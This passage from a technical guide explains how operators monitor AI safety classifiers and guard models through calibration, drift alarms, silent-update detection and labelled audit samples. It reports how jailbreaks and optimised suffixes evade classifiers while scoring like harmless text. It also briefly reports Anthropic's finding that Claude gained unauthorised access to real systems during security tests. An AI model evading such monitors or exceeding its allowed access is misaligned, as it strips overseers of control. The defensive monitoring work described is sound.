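Many papers calculate ECE from the model's confidence in its verdict instead. A score of 0.03 then counts as 97% confidence that the item is harmless, and the calculation compares confidence with accuracy. The two versions can give different numbers for the same gate, so a snapshot should record which one was used.

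A low ECE on live traffic is weak evidence that scores near the threshold are well calibrated. At the example service, only 15% of flagged requests are harmful. If their average score were 0.90, the scores would be too high by 0.75 on average. But flagged requests make up only 0.59% of traffic, so this error would add about 0.4 percentage points to the ECE. The snapshot should therefore keep the whole calibration curve, with narrow bins around the threshold.

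Two other common measures don't use bins. The Brier score is the average of (*s* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. The negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Both depend partly on how well the gate separates harmful items from harmless ones, so they don't measure calibration alone.

### Recalibrating the scores

When scores no longer match frequencies, engineers can fit a function that converts them into better probabilities. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters. If *z* is the gate's logit, the corrected probability is

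*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* × *z* + *b*))).

Engineers choose the *a* and *b* that make the labels of a held-out set most likely. Changing *b* can undo a uniform shift, such as the 0.5 drop in every logit after the update in the earlier example. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T*. A temperature *T* above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, which helps an overconfident gate but can't correct a uniform shift.

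Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. The engineer sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed harm rate falls. If four groups of equal size have harm rates of 2%, 10%, 6% and 40%, the middle two become one group at 8%. The resulting step function can follow any rising curve. Isotonic regression needs more labelled data than Platt scaling, because with few items the steps reflect chance variation.

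Neither method can repair the order of the scores after an update has scrambled it, nor can a new threshold. The snapshot should also include the fitted function, because the threshold now applies to its output.

### How well calibrated guard models are

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for user prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for model replies, at 11.4%. Several guards, including WildGuard and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

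Overconfidence can't explain all of the study's results, however. On prompts containing jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% for WildGuard. At that F1, the error rate is at most 13.4%, and overconfidence alone can't raise the ECE above the error rate. If the figures are right, WildGuard must also have assigned too little confidence to many correct verdicts.

Calibration also depended on which model wrote the replies. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Some of this variation may come from the subsets being small, but it is still a good reason to record the version of the monitored model and take a new snapshot when that model changes, even if the gate stays the same.

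Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one small test set and applied it to the other datasets, but this did little to improve calibration. WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. An operator should therefore fit the correction on labelled items from their own service.

Newer guards have done somewhat better. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and compares how easily it can reconstruct them when the text is labelled safe and when it is labelled unsafe. Its average ECE was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard but had a lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (69% against 78%). A different threshold might close much of that gap.

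Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict can leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1. When the false-positive rate had to stay at 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

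Poor calibration also makes it hard to predict how many uncertain cases people will need to review. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence cutoff so that a guard trained without the paper's calibration method would classify at least 80% of cases without human review. On three new benchmarks, the guard classified only 34% to 42% of cases this way. A review team sized for 20% of cases would have received about three times that many.

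### How precise a threshold is

Even on unchanged traffic, a threshold comes with sampling error. Suppose engineers score 10,000 harmless items and set the threshold so that 50 of them, or 0.5%, reach it. A different sample would have given a slightly different threshold. The 95% interval for the true false-positive rate is approximately

0.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.005 × 0.995 / 10,000) = 0.5% ± 0.14%,

or 0.36% to 0.64%. For the example service, that means between about 3,600 and 6,400 false flags a day. With recall at 90%, precision could be anywhere from 12% to 20%.

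The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the 50 items above the threshold. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many harmless items, and narrowing it to within a tenth of the target on either side requires about 76,000. At a target of 0.1%, only 10 of the 10,000 items reach the threshold, and the interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Repeated texts from the same user add less information than separate ones, so the true intervals are often wider than these.

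Recall estimates are also imprecise, especially when broken down by language or type of harm. If the gate catches 180 of 200 harmful items, the interval is about 85% to 93%, but if it catches 18 of 20 in one language, the interval widens to about 70% to 97%.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, sets thresholds using only harmless items. For each new item, it calculates a conformal p-value, roughly the share of harmless reference items that score at least as high. Acting only when the p-value is below 0.5% keeps the expected false-positive rate below 0.5%, provided that harmless items in live traffic resemble the reference set. This limit holds on average over possible reference sets, so a particular set of 10,000 could still produce a rate of 0.6%.

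### Comparing two snapshots

Running the same items through both versions of a gate makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version flags 50 of 10,000 harmless items and the new one flags 60. If these were two separate samples, the difference could easily be chance. But suppose both versions ran on the same items, and the new one dropped 5 of the old flags and added 15. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Engineers should also check that two runs of the old version don't disagree on as many items.

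Such a comparison can show that the gate has changed on known items, but it can't reveal errors on items unlike them. When novelists' stories more than doubled the example service's false positives, every replay score could have stayed the same. A new kind of attack would also leave the scores unchanged. The operator has to label live traffic to find these errors.

### Detecting silent updates

A vendor can change a model while its name and interface stay the same. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Together AI listed the switch in its changelog, but some other changes never appear in a changelog. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

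If a vendor returns numerical scores or embeddings, the operator can resubmit fixed texts and compare the numbers directly. If the judge returns only text, the operator needs a statistical test. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of a model, and the same from the service under test. It counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. It flags a difference if replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, by more than chance would explain. In simulations, it detected compressed or watermarked models about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

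*You've Changed* (2025) compares text collected on different dates using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that ranks a service's output against about 100 outputs from a trusted local copy of the model. If the models match, the ranks should be evenly spread.

Hourly checks have to be much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between requests, so the test compares averages over many of them. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, against $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. Over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 189 services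 and none on OpenAI's 19. No provider confirmed a change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues used prompts that leave two tokens nearly tied. They found five such prompts for most services and sampled each one 50 times to record a reference, then three times a day. Eight of the 53 services changed within 23 days, including the Mistral model that Together AI had replaced.

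These tests are sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training, which may have no effect on a gate's errors. A positive result is therefore a reason to run the full replay set. Dai and colleagues came closest to doing this for safety decisions, by resubmitting 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week and to several chat models every two weeks. They report that the moderation service stayed constant between public updates but the chat models did not. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks of August 2025, with no announcement from OpenAI. However, rates for single topics can depend on very few pages. For example, two pages accounted for the rise in GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion from 0% to 20%.

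## Setting alarms on the distribution of scores and embeddings

Rescoring a fixed set of texts can detect changes in the gate but not in the traffic. To monitor traffic, engineers compare recent live scores or embeddings with a stored reference, such as the live sample in a calibration snapshot. A distribution alarm fires when the two differ by more than chance would explain. The alarm needs no labels, so it can run continuously, but it can't measure the gate's errors without them. It can fire when traffic has changed but the gate is no less accurate, and it can fail to fire when the gate starts missing attacks, because the overall distribution of scores may barely move.

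### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Engineers can apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to a gate's live scores as well as to a model's text. For each score *x*, let *F*₁(*x*) be the share of recent scores at or below *x*, and *F*₀(*x*) the same share in the reference. The KS statistic is the largest gap between them:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₀(*x*)|.

If 30% of recent requests and 45% of reference requests score at or below 0.02, and the gap is no wider at any other score, *D* is 0.15. When *n* recent and *m* reference scores come from the same distribution, *D* exceeds about

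1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

in 5% of tests. For 100 recent and 500 reference scores, that cutoff is 0.15.

The cutoff shrinks as the samples grow. If the example service compared one day's million requests with another day's, the cutoff would be 0.0019, so a change in the scores of about 0.2% of requests could set off the alarm. Banks have the same problem when they check whether loan applicants still resemble the ones used to build a credit model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test produces a p-value of 0.15%, although few bankers would care about the difference.

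The KS test is also weak in the tails, where a gate's threshold usually is. Suppose harmful requests at the example service double from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic. Daily flags rise from 5,895 to 6,790, which is about eight times the standard deviation expected by chance in the difference between two daily counts. But the widest gap between the two score distributions is about 0.0009, half the KS cutoff for a million requests. The test misses the change because it uses one cutoff for the whole distribution, and that cutoff has to allow for the middle, where chance variation is greatest.

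Counting flags is therefore a useful alarm. It can't identify the cause, since an increase in the false-positive rate from 0.50% to 0.59% would add the same number of flags. Real daily counts also vary more than chance alone would predict, because traffic differs between weekdays and weekends. Another option is the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to differences in the tails. The *Distribution Shift* documentation for DataEval, a data-checking library, recommends the test for rare events but warns that it can react to tail noise that doesn't affect the model's performance.

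Many safety classifiers give large numbers of harmless texts almost identical scores near 0, so code that compares score distributions has to handle ties correctly. Leong found that an early version of his KS monitor overstated the gap between distributions when scores tied. A simple check is to compare a sample with itself, which should give a gap of exactly 0.

### The population stability index

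The population stability index (PSI), which is common in banking, compares binned scores. Engineers divide the reference scores into bins, often ten of equal size, and calculate the share of scores in each bin. If bin *j* held a share *q*ⱼ of the reference and holds *p*ⱼ of recent scores, then

PSI = Σ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × ln(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ).

Identical distributions have a PSI of 0. Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cutoff at 0.2 instead.

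The choice of rule can matter. The earlier update that lowered every logit by 0.5 and more than doubled the gate's misses gives a PSI of about 0.24 with ten equal bins, which is a substantial change under one rule and a small one under the other.

Neither rule accounts for sample size. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) explains that when nothing has changed, PSI divided by (1/*n* + 1/*m*) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of bins. With ten bins and 100 scores in each sample, unchanged traffic would give a PSI above 0.25 in nearly one test in five. With a million scores in each sample, a PSI of 0.00004 would be statistically significant.

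Engineers can also find the cutoff by simulation. They draw many samples of the right size from the reference shares, calculate the PSI of each, and take the value that only 5% exceed.

The choice of bins matters as much as the cutoff. Suppose the example service uses two bins, flagged and passed. Doubling the harmful requests would give a PSI of only about 0.0001. If a fault cut daily flags from 5,895 to 10, the PSI would be about 0.04, which is still "no substantial change" by the rule of thumb. If flags stopped completely, the PSI would be infinite, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero.

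For a rare event such as a flag, the relative change is more informative. Du Pisanie and colleagues review a measure that compares the largest relative change in any bin with a tolerance the owner chooses. When harm doubles, the flagged bin grows by 15%, and the fault shrinks it by 99.8%. But a bin with few expected items can show a large relative change by chance.

They also propose a measure based on effect size, which doesn't depend on the number of items. It gives about 0.01 for the half-point change in the share of men, which is suitably low for a trivial change. But it also gives about 0.01 for the doubling of harmful requests.

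### Maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings

Very different kinds of traffic can receive the same scores. If a service's users switch from cooking questions to tax questions, a good gate will score both near 0, and no test on the scores will detect the change. Embeddings retain much more information about the text than scores do.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings through the similarities between pairs. A common measure of similarity between embeddings *x* and *y* is the Gaussian kernel,

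*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. Engineers often set σ to the median distance between pairs in the reference. The estimate is then

MMD² = (average *k* within recent items) + (average *k* within reference items) − 2 × (average *k* between the two sets).

For example, if the averages within the sets are 0.60 and 0.58 and the average between them is 0.55, MMD² is 0.08. If traffic had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be near 0.

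A permutation test sets the cutoff. The engineer pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². After 1,000 such splits, the alarm fires if the original MMD² is higher than 95% of the recalculated values.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) notes that the computing time grows with the square of the sample size, though it also mentions faster approximations. Comparing two full days at the example service would require computing about 2 trillion similarities, while comparing two samples of 1,000 requires about 2 million. But a new kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic contributes only about ten embeddings to a sample of 1,000. According to DataEval, a batch can pass a drift test while containing a few real anomalies, because the rest of the batch dilutes them.

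Leong tested MMD on 120 streams in which the traffic changed abruptly, and it raised an alarm on the first full window every time. This was an easy test because those windows contained only shifted text. On windows with no shift, its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10% depending on the classifier, but these rates are rough because each is based on only 30 windows.

Engineers can also train a second classifier to tell recent embeddings from reference ones. If its AUC on held-out items stays near 0.5, it can't distinguish them. But embeddings aren't always necessary. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways of detecting shifts and found that two-sample tests worked best when they used a trained classifier to reduce the data's dimensions.

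### CUSUM

KS, PSI and MMD each compare one batch of recent items with the reference, so they can miss a small change that persists over many batches. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method adds up small deviations over time. Let *z*ₜ be the number of standard deviations by which observation *t* exceeds the reference average. The sum starts at 0 and updates as

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*).

The alarm fires when *S*ₜ passes a limit *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* each time pulls the sum back towards 0 during normal operation. A second sum, with the sign of *z* reversed, detects decreases. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend setting *k* to half the shift that the engineer most wants to detect.

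Suppose daily flags at the example service vary with a standard deviation of 300, and harmful requests rise by 20%. The gate then flags about 180 more requests a day, or 0.6 standard deviations, so *k* should be 0.3. With *h* at 5 and independent, normally distributed days, a standard approximation gives a delay of about 15 days and one false alarm about every 200 days. With the same false alarm rate, an alarm that compared each day separately with a fixed limit would take about 41 days. Lowering *h* to 4 would reduce CUSUM's delay to 12 days but double its false alarms.

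### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 tests on unchanged traffic. If an engineer runs it every hour on separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%.

Using separate alarms for each language and product increases the number of false alarms. Fifty alarms, each tested daily at the 1% level, produce a false alarm every two days on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 would run at 0.02%, which keeps the daily chance of any false alarm at or below 1%. However, each alarm then needs a larger change before it fires.

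A sliding window moves forward one item at a time and repeats the test with every new item. Consecutive windows share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than with separate batches, but they still accumulate. Leong therefore set his KS cutoff by running the monitor on 50 streams with no shift, recording the largest KS statistic in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those maxima. This limits false alarms over streams of the same length but not longer ones, and with only 50 streams the cutoff depends mainly on the top two or three values.

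### Tests that remain valid however often engineers check

An anytime-valid test limits the probability that it will ever give a false alarm, however long it runs and however often engineers check it. Conformal test martingales, described in *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019), achieve this by turning the test into a series of fair bets.

Each new score first receives a p-value based on its rank among all the scores so far:

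*p*ₜ = (number of higher scores + *u* × number of equal scores) / *t*,

where the equal scores include the new one and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the traffic hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Now imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the p-values will be small, as they would be if scores rose. After each score, the gambler's wealth changes to

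*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ × *f*(*p*ₜ).

The bet is fair if *f* averages 1 over evenly spread p-values, as *f*(*p*) = 0.3 × *p*^(−0.7) does. With this function, a p-value of 0.5 about halves the wealth, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5, so three p-values of 0.01 in a row would turn 1 unit into more than 400.

On unchanged traffic, no strategy for choosing such bets has an expected profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches *c* times its starting value to 1/*c*. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to set alarms. If the alarm fires when the wealth reaches 100 times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

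The gambler has to choose each bet before seeing the score it applies to. An intermediate version of Leong's code broke this rule by letting the size of the bet depend on the current observation. In a simulation with a fair coin, that version gave false alarms in 40% of 500-step runs, compared with 0.7% for the corrected version.

The guarantee also slows detection. On unchanged traffic, the bet above typically reduces the wealth by about 40% per item, so almost nothing is left after 1,000 items. Setting off an alarm at 100 would then take about 250 consecutive scores with p-values of 0.01, compared with three at the start. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their method restarts the betting at every item, with weights that preserve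 the guarantee, and in one simulation it detected the change up to about 350 times faster.

### Average time between false alarms

Most operators can tolerate an occasional false alarm, so they can use the conformal version of CUSUM. It divides the current wealth by its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a limit γ. Vovk shows that the average wait for a false alarm is at least γ items. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) notes that the method's dependence on the random numbers that break ties is a possible disadvantage. Two runs on the same traffic can therefore raise alarms at different times.

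As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain, a procedure with a finite average wait until its first false alarm is certain to give one eventually. If there were any chance that a false alarm never came, the average wait would be infinite.

The average wait before a false alarm can also be long even when many false alarms come early, if the other waits are very long. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a procedure whose average wait is at least *A* items and whose chance of a false alarm within the first *m* items is at most *m*/*A*. To keep that chance at or below 10% in a month of 30 million requests, the example service would set *A* to 300 million.

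Such a strict limit adds relatively little delay. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that, for the best procedures, the delay grows with the logarithm of the average wait before a false alarm. Raising that wait from 1 million to 300 million items would lengthen the delay by only about 41%.

These guarantees assume that unchanged traffic arrives in no particular order. Live traffic has daily and weekly cycles, and one user may send hundreds of similar requests in a row. A valid test will detect such patterns and raise an alarm, even though nothing has gone wrong. Prinster and colleagues note that harmless shifts in general can trigger alarms, and they propose a weighted martingale that adapts to mild ones.

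A test can also allow for small differences. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares two versions of a model by scoring their replies to the same prompts for toxicity or another behaviour. The test keeps a betting score, called wealth, which grows when a small neural network trained on earlier scores can tell the versions apart. At every step, the test divides the wealth by a constant slightly above 1, so that differences smaller than the auditor's chosen tolerance don't make it grow on average.

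### How the alarms performed on safety classifiers

Leong ran the most detailed test of these alarms on safety classifiers, reported in a corrected version of the paper that withdraws several earlier claims. He monitored two small classifiers based on DeBERTa and two larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched abruptly to 300 prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore), long multi-turn texts, real jailbreaks from public collections, and prompts with suffixes that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier. He tested each combination of classifier and prompt kind with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 items, for a total of 800 runs.

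The KS monitor passed in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), where passing meant firing after the switch and not firing on a matching stream with no switch. It fired on the switched stream in every run. In the 106 runs it failed, it fired before the switch, on the matching stream, or both. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 items. False alarm rates on the matching streams ranged from 2.0% for one DeBERTa classifier to 9.5% for the other.

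The detection delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. Llama Guard's monitor took 94 items to detect Singlish prompts and 28 to detect optimised suffixes, while the main DeBERTa classifier's monitor took 32 and 37. A cutoff tuned on one classifier may therefore work poorly on another.

These results are weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a loss of accuracy. The traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, a far larger change than would be normal in a real service. Some of the shifted texts were also flawed. For example, the test program kept only the first 1,000 characters of the long multi-turn texts, so two-thirds of them contained no harmful passage when the classifiers scored them. The matching streams also shared prompts with the streams used to set the cutoffs, so the false-alarm rates aren't an independent check.

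Ordinary variety in harmless traffic caused many more false alarms. Leong calibrated the monitor for the main DeBERTa classifier on one dataset, then ran it on the mixed harmless traffic from his test with creative writing. He left out the prompts that had scored above 0.5, so a gate with that threshold would have let all the remaining texts through. The false alarm rate still rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%.

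Even the lower rates would be too high for continuous use at the example service. The control streams in the main study were 500 items long, so the service's million daily requests would make 2,000 such streams. If a 4.3% rate applied to each stream, the team would get about 86 false alarms a day. At 23.4% it would get 468, and after recalibration it would still get 52. Getting only one a month would require a rate of about 1 in 60,000 per 500 items, and 50 test streams are too few to verify a rate that low.

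Leong also simulated streams of harmless traffic with a small, steady share of harmful texts mixed in. The table shows the lowest share that each method detected in at least 80% of streams. EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) is a running average that gives recent scores more weight.

| Method | Lowest share detected | Average delay at that share | Average delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
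| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 items | 1,421 items |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 items | 88 items |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 items | 97 items |

At the 12% share, KS detected the change in only 55% of streams. The comparison favours CUSUM and EWMA for weak, persistent changes, but it used artificial scores and only 20 streams for each share. Leong also left conflicting results for CUSUM unresolved. Its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic rose to 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Operators should test CUSUM on their own traffic before relying on it.

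If harmful requests double from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, the increase of 0.1 percentage points is a fortieth of the smallest share that CUSUM detected. Daily flag counts can reveal such a small change only because they combine a million requests.

Martingales didn't detect changes faster than KS in these experiments. An earlier version of the paper reported that a betting test did better on weak shifts, but that test used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. When both used the same 500, KS took 27.5 items on average to detect abrupt shifts and the betting test took 35.7. Leong's other martingale method starts a new series of bets with each item and keeps the latest 50. It gave false alarms in at most 1% of streams without separate tuning for each classifier, though Leong didn't prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds when the method keeps reusing a fixed reference. It was also much less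 sensitive on the larger models. When shifted texts made up 20% of traffic, it detected the shift in 13% of Llama Guard's streams, compared with 97% for KS.

### Choosing the reference, the window and the alarm level

The reference should contain the same mix of traffic as the period it will be compared with. For most services, this means at least a full week, so that it includes nights and weekends. A larger reference also makes the alarm more sensitive. When Leong mixed 30% shifted texts into the traffic, KS detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500, because the cutoff could fall from 0.29 to 0.19.

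A frozen reference eventually becomes outdated, and the alarm then fires constantly. For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which engineers replace regularly with recent traffic. But a rolling reference can hide slow drift. If flags rise by 1% a week, each week looks almost the same as the last, yet after a year the gate flags 68% more requests. Operators can catch slow drift by running one alarm against last week's traffic and another against the original frozen reference.

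The window length determines both the delay and the smallest change that the alarm can detect. With a very large reference sample, the KS cutoff is about 0.14 for a window of 100 items and 0.014 for 10,000. The example service receives 10,000 requests in about 14 minutes, so the longer window adds little delay. A service with 1,000 requests a day would need ten days to fill it.

With very large windows, tests detect changes too small to matter. Engineers can decide on the smallest gap worth investigating and choose the sample size to match. For example, the KS cutoff falls to 0.02 when both samples contain about 9,200 items. One of DataEval's tests applies a similar limit by treating every batch as having at most 75 items, so only a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations or more triggers it.

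The alarm level should depend on how many false alarms the team can investigate. A test with a 2.6% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every 38 days if it runs once a day, but 52 a day if it runs on every 500 requests in a service that receives a million requests a day. Sampling only one request from each session also reduces false alarms, because a burst of similar requests from one user can otherwise look like a change in overall traffic.

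### What the alarms detect and miss

Four changes from earlier examples show how little the size of a distribution shift reveals about the harm.

| Change at the example service | Effect on the gate | Largest KS gap | Flags a day (normally 5,895) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update lowers every logit by 0.5 | Recall falls from 90% to 78% | 0.20 | 1,830 |
| Fiction grows to 1% of harmless traffic | False positives more than double | at least 0.006 | 12,000 |
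| Harmful requests double | Misses double | 0.0009 | 6,790 |
| An update lowers only harmful logits | Recall falls from 90% to 50% | 0.0005 | 5,495 |

A KS alarm with a window of 1,000 and a reference of 10,000 has a cutoff of about 0.045. It would detect the first change within a couple of minutes and none of the others. With a full day's traffic in both samples, it would also detect the fiction. In either case, it would be unlikely to detect the last change, even though that change causes by far the most misses. A sudden 7% drop in daily flags might reveal it, but many teams would dismiss a drop that size as ordinary variation.

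Distribution alarms are most useful for abrupt changes that affect many requests, such as an unannounced model update or a large new customer. They also detect broken inputs well. If an upstream fault causes 5% of requests to reach the gate as empty text, those requests all get the same score, and the KS gap approaches 0.05. A similar spike at one score appears when a judge's unreadable replies all get the same default score.

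These alarms have difficulty detecting rare harm because harmless requests make up almost all of the distribution. Successful evasion is harder to detect because an attacker who gets past a gate has made a harmful request score like a harmless one. Leong tested this with 22 attack texts that had evaded the main DeBERTa classifier. Most of them scored about 0.01, and the monitor on that classifier's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave the same texts an average score of 0.78, but the monitor on its scores fired in only 14 of 40 runs.

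## Measuring the gate's errors with few labels

People have to label live requests to count the gate's errors, because distribution alarms can't do this. False flags are the easier errors to measure. If reviewers label 500 of the example service's 5,895 daily flags and judge 76 of those 500 harmful, precision is about 15%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 18%.

Misses are much harder to count, because only 100 of the 994,105 requests that pass the gate each day are harmful. A reviewer reading random passed requests would find about one miss in every 10,000. A team that labels 3,000 a day would therefore find none on about three days in four. When a random sample of *n* requests contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/*n*, or 0.1% here. That allows almost 1,000 misses a day, ten times the true number. Since the gate catches 900 harmful requests a day, the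 sample is consistent with a recall anywhere from 48% to 100%.

### Sampling by score

An audit sample is a set of live items that the operator selects with known probabilities and has people label. If the gate ranks requests reasonably well, most misses score just below the threshold, so the operator should sample that range more often. The selection probabilities can differ between score bands as long as each item is weighted by the inverse of its probability, so that a harmful request with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten.

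The table applies this to the example service, with the normally distributed logits assumed earlier. It shows a typical day's result from 4,000 labels.

| Score band | Passed requests | True misses | Chance of selection | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 18,000 | 69 | 1 in 10 | 1,800 | 7 | 70 |
| Middle | 136,000 | 29 | 1 in 100 | 1,360 | 0 | 0 |
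| Lowest | 840,105 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 840 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 994,105 | 100 | | 4,000 | 7 | 70 |

Over many days the estimates average 100, but any one can be far off. Finding a single harmful request in the middle band would have raised this estimate to 170. The standard error is about 75 misses, compared with 157 for 4,000 labels spread evenly over all passed requests. An evenly spread sample would need about 17,800 labels to match the standard error of 75. Averaging over 30 days reduces the standard error to about 14 but requires 120,000 labels.

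The saving depends on how well the gate ranks requests. Even if none of the 840 labels in the lowest band reveals a miss, that band could still contain up to about 3,000 misses, a weaker limit than 3,000 evenly spread labels gave for all passed requests. Successful attacks can score very low, as most did in Leong's test, and a service facing many such attacks would have most of its misses in the lowest band. The operator therefore has to keep sampling that band, and can choose some items by other signals, such as an account's history or a second model's score.

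*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) introduces GLIDE, an open-source library that includes code for sampling in bands and for active sampling, which sends people more of the items whose machine labels are least certain.

Weights can't correct for items that had no chance of selection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search with this flaw. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and reported three incidents in July 2026. But the automated search had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident.

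Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It could still have missed an incident that left none of those signs. Labelling a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would give an upper bound on the number of such incidents.

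### How platforms measure prevalence

Social media companies have run audit samples for years. Meta's enforcement reports define prevalence as the share of all content views that were views of violating content. The company samples views, has reviewers label the content shown in each, and samples more heavily where violations are more common. For the rarest violations, it publishes only an upper limit on prevalence because its samples contain too few cases to estimate a rate.

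YouTube publishes a similar measure, the violative view rate. In April 2021 it reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% of views for the last quarter of 2020. Pinterest's engineers have described a more automated method. They use a model's risk scores to choose which content to sample, weight the results to correct the bias this introduces, and use a language model for most of the labelling. The language model's mistakes will bias the estimate unless the engineers correct for its error rates.

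These companies count views because a harmful post does more damage when more people see it. Each request to a gate usually comes from one user, so counting requests is reasonable, although an operator may want to give severe harms more weight.

The published rates measure what remains after enforcement. The closest equivalent at the example service is the 100 misses as a share of passed requests, about 0.01%. That share would halve if half the attackers gave up, even if recall stayed at 90%. To judge the gate, an operator needs the number of harmful requests it caught as well as the number it missed.

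### Alarms on the error rate

With a steady supply of labels, an operator can set an alarm on errors instead of scores. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a rule that ignores changes in traffic unless they make the model worse. The alarm fires when

*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε.

Here *U*₀ is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the original labelled data, *L*ₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and ε is the increase the owner will tolerate. The owner can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit.

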